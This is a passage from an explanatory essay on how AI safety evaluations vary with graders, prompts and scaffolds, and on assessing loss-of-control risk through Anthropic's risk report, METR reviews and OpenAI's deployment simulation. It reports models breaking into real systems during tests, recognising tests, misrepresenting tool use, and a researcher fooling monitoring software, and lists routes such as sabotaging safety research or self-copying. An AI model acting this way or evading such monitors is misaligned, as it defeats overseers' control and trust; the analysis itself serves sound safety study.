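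The same difference matters for the invented medical chatbot that gives unsafe advice in 2% of conversations. If it fails on the same 20 questions every time, the developer can find those questions and fix the chatbot's answers to them. If it has a 2% chance of failing on every question, the developer has no particular set of answers to fix, and the same version may pass a test one day and fail it the next.

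Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that benchmark results for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, depend on the evaluator's choices. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. The same agent often succeeded at a task in one run and failed at it in another under identical conditions. Agents often handled real technical faults well, such as a service that timed out, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

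Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while the researchers' overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. They call their findings preliminary, and newer models may be more consistent. The comment gives no average size for the differences between runs, but simple arithmetic shows how much they can matter. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on every task, and an evaluator runs each task five times:

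| What counts as passing a task | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average over the five runs | 70% |
| At least one success | 99.8% |
| At least three successes | 84% |
| Five successes | 17% |

A company that wants an agent to pay its invoices should look at the last row. An evaluator who worries about criminals using the agent should look at the second row, because a criminal can keep trying. Likewise, if a chatbot complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

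### Choices that error bars leave out

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests. The people who build a test must define the harm, write the prompts, choose a grader and decide how many attempts to allow. The usual error margin does not show how much the score would change if they had chosen differently.

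Reporting the best score from several prompts can overstate performance even when the prompts are equally good. If an evaluator tries 20 versions of the instructions on the 198 questions above, once each, and reports the best result, random variation between runs would by itself raise the reported score by about 3 points on average. The evaluator can avoid this by using some questions to choose the prompt and reporting the score on the others.

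For agents, the evaluator must also choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks to see how closely rankings would stay the same under other conditions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, rankings of specific model-scaffold combinations scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves, regardless of scaffold, scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

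More tasks would hardly have helped. For one benchmark, their formula for the reliability of a ranking of models is:

reliability = M/(M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

Reliability is the share of the variance in models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. With t tasks and s scaffolds, it equals M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(ts)), where M is the variance due to those lasting differences, T is the variance that arises because some models suit particular tasks, S is the same for scaffolds, and E is leftover variance. Suppose M, T and S are all 1 and E is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because adding tasks doesn't shrink S/s. Using 25 tasks and four scaffolds takes the same number of runs as the first design and gives a reliability of 0.76.

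Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Their benchmarks test abilities such as programming and customer service rather than safety, so the figures may not hold for safety tests. But the formula also applies with graders in place of scaffolds.

### One choice at a time, or all of them together

In the simplest sensitivity analysis, the evaluator starts from one version of a test, changes a single choice, records the new score and changes the choice back before trying another. This requires few runs and the results are easy to read, but it can miss effects that appear only when two choices change together. A multiverse analysis, which psychologists and statisticians proposed in 2016, covers every defensible combination of choices. With three graders, two simulated users, three standards of evidence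 and four kinds of conversation, changing one choice at a time requires nine versions of the test, while the full multiverse requires 72.

Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, applied the idea to a test of whether chatbots deceive users. ASSERT is a Microsoft tool that runs a safety test from a written list of the evaluator's choices, so others can see and change those choices.

The researchers first defined deception as any statement or omission that would materially mislead a user, given the facts and documents supplied with the scenario. They rejected a definition based on intent because a transcript can't show what a system intended. They also rejected one limited to plainly false statements because it would miss misleading omissions.

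Their test covered six kinds of deception, such as inventing a source, in four situations. In one situation, for example, the user states something false. With five scenarios for each pairing, that made 120. In the starting version, Grok 4.3 played the user for six turns, and GPT-5.5 both answered as the chatbot and graded the conversations against ten criteria. A conversation passed only if it met every criterion that applied. GPT-5.5 passed 82% of the time, and its score then changed as follows:

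| What the researchers changed | GPT-5.5's pass rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing: graded the same conversations five more times | 81–83% |
| Nothing: generated new conversations three times | 82–87% |
| The situation | 77–87% |
| The simulated user | 82% to above 90% |
| The evidence needed to fail a conversation | About 80% to above 90% |
| The grader | 80–95% |

Changing the situation and the standard of evidence together produced rates from 73% to 97%, a wider range than either change produced alone. The effect of combining choices is clearest in the results for three chatbots and three graders:

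| Chatbot tested | Graded by GPT-5.5 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.7 | Graded by Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

Starting from the top left, switching the grader to Grok 4.3 adds 13 points, and switching the chatbot to Grok 4.3 subtracts 32. Grok 4.3 scored 97% when it graded itself, although someone who had tested only those two changes might have expected 63%.

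GPT-5.5 beats Claude Opus 4.7 by 18 points under one grader and loses by 17 under another. With 120 conversations per chatbot, both gaps are too large to attribute to chance. Two rival companies could therefore publish opposite conclusions, each with a respectable error margin. As graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each ranked themselves first, which suggests favouritism, but Grok 4.3 did not, and the three scores it gave are so close that their order may be due to chance.

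Two graders can also report similar pass rates while disagreeing about which conversations failed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the GPT-5.5 chatbot nearly the same pass rate, but they disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations and agreed on only ten failures. Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter about small concessions under pressure, and GPT-5.5 about literal errors of fact. Asking for one overall verdict instead of ten separate ones did not remove the disagreement.

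Adding criteria can also make a chatbot look worse without any change in its behaviour. If a grader wrongly finds a fault 2% of the time on each of ten criteria, and these errors are independent, it will fail 18% of flawless conversations. GPT-5.5's failure rate in the starting version was also 18%, though this match doesn't show that those failures were false alarms.

The ranges above leave out one of the largest choices, how to define deception, because Fogliato and colleagues kept their definition fixed throughout. The comparison of graders also can't show which grader was right. To find out, evaluators need a sample of conversations that people have graded carefully, and those people may also disagree, as the psychiatrists who rated mental health chatbots did.

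### What evaluators should report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft guidance AI 800-2 in January 2026. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators document what they want to measure and how they will use the results, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. It also discusses sensitivity analyses and suggests considering results for individual questions alongside the total. The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting.

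In July 2026, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU published guidance aimed at third-party evaluators, which refers them to NIST's draft for more detail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* includes these recommendations:

| Choice | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|
| Construct | Define it precisely and say what the test leaves out |
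| Prompts | Record each version, the reason for each change and its effect, and keep separate questions for the final score |
| Model settings | Record the version, the provider, the amount of reasoning allowed and whether safeguards were on |
| Automated grader | Check it against human judgments on a representative sample |
| Attempts | Record the number of runs per question and the rule for combining them |
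| Uncertainty | Report standard errors or intervals |

The network built on NIST's draft, so the broad agreement between the two documents isn't independent support for either. Both focus on what models can do. The network's guidance excludes refusal tests and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't formally cover AIR-Bench or a deception test like ASSERT's, although most of its advice would apply to them.

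An evaluator could follow every row of the table and still publish a ranking that would be reversed with a different grader. The network suggests that evaluators consider using several graders, but doesn't ask them to show how the conclusion changes with each one. The recorded choices show which grader the evaluator used, but a reader needs the transcripts or a second set of results to learn what a different grader would have given.

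### Whether a multiverse can make anything look uncertain

One objection to multiverse analysis is that an evaluator who tries enough combinations of choices will find some that overturn any result. This is partly right. Adding combinations can widen the range of scores but never narrow it, so a company could obscure a bad result by adding strange combinations. Fogliato and colleagues accept that a multiverse is only as informative as the alternatives it includes.

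Evaluators should be strict about which choices are defensible enough to include in a multiverse analysis. For driverless cars, a human baseline that confuses crashes with crashed vehicles is a mistake, so it should be left out. A national baseline with no correction for unreported crashes is harsh on the cars but arguable, so it could be included. Evaluators should also list the alternatives, with a reason for each, before they see any results, which makes it harder to pick combinations based on the answer those combinations give.

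Scores based on different definitions should be reported separately. If one evaluator counts misleading omissions as deception and another counts only false statements, their scores may differ and both be correct, because they measure different things. Combining them in one range would make a disagreement about the definition look like measurement error.

In practice, some results change little across a multiverse. When Fogliato and colleagues tested whether chatbots infer sensitive facts about people, such as their religion, no change they tried moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points. But in tests of how chatbots respond to people in crisis, the choice of situations moved the overall rate by more than 30 points. Even in the deception test, Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Grok 4.3 under all three graders, although one of the gaps was only two points.

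Reporting which evaluator choices reverse a ranking is more useful than reporting the percentage of combinations of choices in which each chatbot wins. If chatbot A loses to chatbot B only when the grader ignores misleading omissions, a buyer who cares about omissions can still choose A. If A wins in 60 of 72 combinations, that doesn't mean there is an 83% chance that A is safer, because the combinations are not a random sample. Adding three more graders that resemble the first would change the percentage without adding much information.

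Cost is a more serious limit than false uncertainty. Ten choices with three options each make 59,049 combinations, and each new simulated user or set of prompts requires new conversations. Changing the grader is much cheaper because the evaluator can regrade existing transcripts. The grader was also the most consistent source of large changes across the four topics that Fogliato and colleagues tested, so an evaluator with a small budget should vary the grader first.

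## Loss of control: a risk without an accepted metric

Loss of control has no accepted test, so evaluators can't check a doubtful result by changing the grader and rerunning the test, as they can for deception. Song and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The definition covers both systems that actively undermine control and people who passively give it up.

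Assessing this risk requires evidence of a system's capabilities, such as evading oversight or acquiring money and computers. It also requires evidence of its propensities, meaning how often and why it would use those capabilities against its developer's wishes. Companies test for many of these separately, but there is no agreed way to turn the results into a probability that people lose control. In 2025, Song and colleagues reported that expert opinion on loss of control in the next several years ranged from "implausible" to "likely".

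### Why some risks resist measurement

A loss-of-control catastrophe has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. If each of the past four years counts as one trial, four years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual probability above 53%, since (1 − 0.53)⁴ is about 0.05. Even that weak bound applies only to the models of those years, not to next year's.

Evaluators can count near misses instead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then scanned a broader selection of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

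Anthropic gets a rate of one in 47,000 if it divides the first three incidents by the size of the first scan, and one in 120 million if it divides all four by the size of the wider scan. A break-in was probably impossible in most of the wider scan's 481 million transcripts, because only 9.2 million showed signs of internet access. More data would improve such rates, but turning them into a probability of catastrophe requires knowing how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Road safety researchers can compare injury crashes with deaths because they have records of both.

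People also disagree about what counts as loss of control, and more data can't settle that. In all four incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The count is four if unauthorised access is enough, but it may be zero if the system must be pursuing goals that its developer opposes. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration explained such incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked the statement back. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures other important issues. Evaluators can publish a separate count for each definition, but they can't tell from the transcripts which definition is right.

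Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 test conversations. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But if the model recognised 900 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are informative, and the bound rises to 3%. Records of real use and of the model's reasoning can reduce this problem, but they would not remove it for a model that was good enough at concealment.

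Some harm is too diffuse or delayed to show up as an event. Officials might rely on AI advice for a few more decisions each year until nobody in their department could check it, and no single day would mark the loss of control. Researchers who study how chatbots affect children's reasoning face the same difficulty, since the effects may take 15 years to appear and few children will have grown up without AI to serve as a comparison. More data would help, but it might arrive too late. Song and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may make prevention impossible.

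Measurement can be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default. Isolating the model makes the test safer but less realistic, and perhaps easier for the model to recognise as a test. Extra access doesn't remove this trade-off, and a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape human control would risk causing the escape.

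Missing access is the easiest of these problems to solve, at least in principle. Outsiders usually can't see a company's unreleased models or how its staff use them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies. The only obstacle to doing such an assessment earlier was that the companies had to agree to it.

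### Anthropic's argued case

Without a metric, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Anthropic has been developing its version since 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions on their own "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".

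The next increase came in August, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised its rating of the risk of "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from very low to low. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The report covers models that the company had by 15 July. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The fear is that a model would use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

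*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a walkthrough on the forum LessWrong, explains how the argument is structured. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe. A model might hold back effort on safety research or sabotage particular projects. It might plant code or training data that helps a future misaligned model, copy itself to outside computers, or keep running undetected inside Anthropic. It might also interfere with other AI developers or with major governments.

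For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic then breaks the risk into three factors, which are roughly:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if nothing stops it × chance that safeguards fail

The grades are verbal:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
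| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | No grade | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and present only in particular situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

Anthropic uses several kinds of evidence in place of a metric. It had not found severe, widespread misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. The models it deliberately trained to be misaligned did not behave subtly, so it expects it would notice similar behaviour elsewhere. It also tests each new model's behaviour and monitors how staff use the model.

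Much of this evidence depends on one claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If a model had them, finding no misalignment would be much weaker evidence that there is none, and the model would also be more likely to get past the safeguards. Covert capabilities can therefore worsen more than one factor in the formula at once, so an analyst who estimates the factors separately may get the wrong answer.

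Invented numbers show by how much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. Without them, it has a 1% chance of being severely misaligned, and the safeguards would fail 10% of the time. With them, the figures are 20% and 80%. The chance of severe misalignment that gets past the safeguards is:

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.7%

An analyst who averaged each factor first would get a 2.9% chance of misalignment and a 17% chance that safeguards fail. Multiplying those gives only 0.5%.

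The best public evidence about covert capabilities comes from an experiment in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. That conclusion is reasonable only as long as models have to write out their plans where a monitor can read them.

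Anthropic's argument about safeguards is a chain. A misaligned model would probably try more than once, many attempts would happen where monitors can see them, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and staff would then act. If monitors cover a share m of the model's activity and detect a share d of the bad attempts there, the chance that they miss all of n attempts is:

(1 − m × d)ⁿ

With m at 80% and d at 50%, monitors miss a single attempt 60% of the time but miss all of five attempts 8% of the time. The formula assumes that the chance of detecting each attempt is independent of the others. If all five exploit the same blind spot, the monitors may miss every one. Anthropic applies this chain only to harms it could reverse and argues separately about irreversible ones, where detection on the third attempt might come too late.

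The walkthrough's author finds the argument about unlisted routes unsatisfying because it amounts to Anthropic having tried hard to think of others. Anthropic's own record supports this criticism. In its February report, Anthropic overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, which ran with filters against biological weapons turned off. After finding the gap, it raised its February rating of that risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic added that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist. The gap concerned misuse, not misalignment, but any argued case can fail in the same way because no step in it tests for a hazard that nobody listed.

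The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it is weak evidence on the main question, since a model with strong covert capabilities could also write a reassuring review.

### METR's review of the case

METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. These positions are compatible, because a reviewer can accept a conclusion and still object to the method used to reach it.

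Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence but not whether the evidence was complete. A review of this kind would have been unlikely to find the unfiltered contractor platforms in February. It also couldn't make up for evidence that Anthropic hadn't examined when it published the Risk Report, such as the transcripts of the AISI exercise. Anthropic released its analysis of those transcripts three days after METR's review.

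METR (2026) had more evidence for an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic supplied material that wasn't public. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before Anthropic announced a new policy on access for independent evaluators, so they expect future reviews to have different terms.

Anthropic could also redact the October review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback without altering its conclusions. A veto can still distort what the public sees, even if a company rarely uses it. If evaluators write five favourable and five critical reviews, and companies block three of the critical ones, readers will see five favourable reviews and only two critical ones.

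There is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, states that the evaluators did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. This makes it less likely that Anthropic habitually blocks unfavorable reviews, though readers cannot count reviews that never appeared. Readers also cannot tell what was left out of the Risk Report itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report moderately reassuring, assuming the company had not silently omitted the worst.

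### Warning indicators, expert estimates and safety margins

A warning indicator is an observable sign that a risk may be getting closer. For example, Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Such automation matters for loss of control because models that speed up their own development could improve faster than people can learn to oversee them. People can use an indicator without knowing the probability of catastrophe, but they still have to agree on whether the sign has appeared.

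In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

A commenter on the LessWrong walkthrough quotes one definition from Anthropic's policy, a doubling of the rate of progress from before AI assistance. Whether progress meets this threshold can depend on the comparison period. Suppose a score for AI capabilities now rises by 18 points a year. That is 1.8 times as fast as in a period when it rose by 10 points a year, which falls short of doubling, but 2.25 times as fast as in a slightly earlier period when it rose by 8 points a year. Some of the increase might also come from extra computer chips rather than from AI's help.

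Indicators can also become less useful over time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post on the report, notes that the company's best tests of research tasks have saturated and that it is now less confident in its rating of this risk as low. A saturated test can show that models have passed a warning level, but not how far past it they are. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

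Expert estimates do not require a test. Organisers can ask specialists for probabilities, let them see one another's reasons, and ask again, which is the core of the Delphi method. These estimates cost little and can cover events that have never happened. But nobody can check them, because testing a forecaster's calibration requires a record of many past predictions, and nobody can build one for extinction. Success on shorter-term questions is only indirect evidence, and the forecasters who predicted the results of the laboratory biology trial overestimated how many participants would succeed.

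A single expert's numbers can also seem to conflict. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI "will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years" and, on another occasion, putting the existential threat at more than 50%. The higher figure has no deadline, so the two may be consistent. Anyone collecting such estimates needs to ask every expert about the same event over the same period.

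Safety margins deal with uncertainty by making a developer stop early. Suppose a company believes that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on some test. Better prompting might reveal 8 points of ability that the evaluators missed, and tools that users add after release might contribute 7 more. The company should then act when the model scores 45%. Song and colleagues point out that better measurement would make large margins unnecessary. But a margin has to be subtracted from an estimate of the score at which a model becomes dangerous, and for loss of control nobody knows whether 60% on any existing test is the right estimate.

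### Whether to use numbers

Anthropic gives its grades in words. People who favour numbers argue that a rough probability with stated bounds exposes assumptions that words conceal. The argument about unknown, severe misalignment in most situations is a good test of this claim. A reader could take "very unlikely" to mean a probability of 0.1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated to mean that safeguards fail 20% to 45% of the time. Anthropic does not grade the harm, so we can suppose that misalignment which gets past the safeguards leads to catastrophe 10% to 100% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of catastrophe between 0.002% and 2.25%.

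Two readers could therefore accept every step of the argument and still disagree about the result by a factor of a thousand. Verbal ratings also make it hard to compare companies, because two developers could both call their risk low when one means 0.01% and the other 1%. Trends are hard to follow too, because Anthropic's ratings rose from "very low" to "very low, but higher" to "low" in less than a year, and outsiders can't tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

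People can also use numbers to find where they disagree. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) put about 90% on the claim that current AI systems do roughly what developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If that is true now, he put 80% on it remaining true up to early superintelligence. He believed that even then, the risk of existential catastrophe from misalignment would exceed 10% because of the rare exceptions. Together these figures imply a total risk of at least about 7% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072). The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he disagreed with the last claim, so the two could discuss the rare exceptions instead of whether AI is dangerous.

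The case against numbers is that they make guesses look more precise than they are. Every input behind the bounds of 0.002% and 2.25% was invented, but the bounds look like measurements. A journalist may quote only the upper figure, and a company only the lower one. If a regulator set a limit of 1%, developers would have an incentive to adjust their guesses until the estimate came out at 0.9%, and no outcome would prove them wrong. Song and colleagues add that the usual methods of quantifying risk, which come from insurance, work well for harms with a price but can miss risks that interact or affect whole systems.

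This objection is strong against a single overall estimate but weaker against estimates for the separate steps. An evaluator can test how often monitors catch planted attempts at sabotage and revise that figure if it proves wrong, but has no comparable way to check a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Companies could therefore give a range for each step, say whether it comes from tests or judgment, and show which range affects the conclusion most.

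### What the EU's code requires

NIST asks organisations to document the risks they can't measure. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks for more. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models.

A developer that signs this chapter has to decide in advance which risks it will accept. Normally it defines measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer can use other criteria, but it has to justify them. It also has to add a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, tests that miss some of a model's abilities, and safeguards that people or models get around.

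The exception doesn't apply to four risks that the code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers therefore have to define measurable tiers for loss of control, even though it has no accepted metric. They can do so because the tiers are based on capabilities, not on the probability of losing control. For example, a company might define a tier as the ability to complete a month of AI research without human help.

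Under the code, the risk itself can still be estimated in words, either with a grade such as "moderate" or with a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", as well as in numerical ranges.

The requirement gives regulators something they can check, and it stops companies from citing the lack of a metric as a reason to set no limit. But it relies on capabilities, which are only a proxy for the risk. A company could put two equally capable models in the same tier even if one of them often deceived its users. The code allows companies to include propensities in their tiers but doesn't require it, and propensities are harder to measure.

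### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks much of the discussion about auditing AI companies is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the tests. AI might also suddenly speed up its own development, which makes it hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead.

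She would therefore have outside investigators produce new evidence instead of checking prepared claims, and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods in enough detail to test whether they work. Scientists outside the industry, who would also be harmed by a catastrophe but gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

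Cotra accepts that this openness has limits. METR explained its methods in its report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but did not include the prompts or code. Full publication could also cause harm, for example if future models learned from it how monitors work.

METR faced a stricter limit in its next large investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic shared extensive internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a commercial reason but also a plausible safety reason, since faster competitors would leave everyone less time to solve these problems. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't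 discuss.

Even with this access, researchers at both organisations found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and they remained very uncertain about how to combine it. This uncertainty is the best argument for Cotra's proposal, because other scientists might interpret the same data differently but have to rely on METR's judgment while the data stay secret.

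## Checking OpenAI's safety tests against real use

Nobody can check a forecast of loss of control against past cases, because there are none. But a company with millions of users can measure the rate of everyday misbehaviour, such as hateful replies, after a model's release and compare it with the rate forecast beforehand. This comparison directly tests predictive validity. OpenAI has begun making such comparisons with a method it calls deployment simulation.

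### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, from which software has removed names and account details. They pick users' messages at random, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
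3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, labels each reply. The share it labels as hateful, for example, is the forecast for hate.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a joke about a neighbour and then for a crueller one about the neighbour's religion. The researchers would delete GPT-5.2's second joke, let GPT-5.4 answer the same request and have the grader check the answer.

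Deployment simulation uses the mix of requests that people recently made, so unlike AIR-Bench, it doesn't need separate data on how common each type of request is.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dated August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying to users about the use of tools. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, were:

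| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | None |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Too low by a factor of 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Too low by a factor of 1.7 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Too low by a factor of 3.5 |

The Decoder reported that the simulation predicted trends correctly 92% of the time. That is 12 of 13 cases, counting only disallowed content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got seven of the 13 right. Three of its six misses were about extremism. The models failed none of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict any change.

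A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change by that much. Across all 27 comparisons of disallowed content, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 and the older test in 16. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 and the older test in 9. A developer can usually tolerate a wrong prediction about a small change, but the simulation's 92% accuracy on larger changes doesn't mean that a predicted rise is 92% likely to be real.

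OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports the other widely quoted figure, a median error of a factor of 1.5. Suppose OpenAI forecasts that a new model will misbehave in 4 of every 10,000 replies. If the forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, the true rate is either 6 or about 2.7 per 10,000. Because 1.5 is the median, the true rate should fall within that range for about half of such forecasts. On a service that sends 100 million replies a day, the forecast is 40,000 bad replies, and the range is about 27,000 to 60,000.

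That is precise enough to distinguish a problem that affects one reply in 2,500 from one that affects one in 100,000. But if the company's limit were 5 in 10,000, a forecast of 4 in 10,000 would give little assurance that the model was under it. Forecasts that were too low, the more dangerous error, were also more common. In the 27 comparisons, the forecast was too low 18 times, too high eight times and exactly right once.

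The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was much further off. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this to the user as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. If a forecast of 4 in 10,000 were too low by the same factor, the true rate would be 84 in 10,000.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and compared this with its real behaviour. Both sets of user requests came from the same period, so most of the remaining difference must have come from the simulation, such as tools that worked differently from the real ones. Without this source of error, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI can probably fix much of this, and says it has since replaced the software it suspected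 of causing the problem.

### A simple baseline that was hard to beat

The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Deployment simulation beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but not on the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance. Among the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the forecast in eight.

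This result is disappointing for the method as a source of exact rates, but the baseline can never show that a new model is worse. A developer could use the old rate as the starting estimate and investigate if the simulation shows a large change.

The word "forecast" also needs some qualification, because the successful predictions came after GPT-5.4's release. OpenAI registered its first predictions before the release, on 6 March 2026, and those did not significantly beat either the previous rates or the older test. The researchers then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. These at first appeared to beat the older test clearly, but the researchers later found mistakes in their analysis, including one that had made the older test look worse than it was. After they corrected the mistakes, the advantage was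 only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

Williams and colleagues disclose all of this and say the corrected result should not count as confirmation. Their openness makes the paper more credible, but the method still has to succeed with predictions that researchers finish before a release and don't revise afterward.

### When models recognise a test

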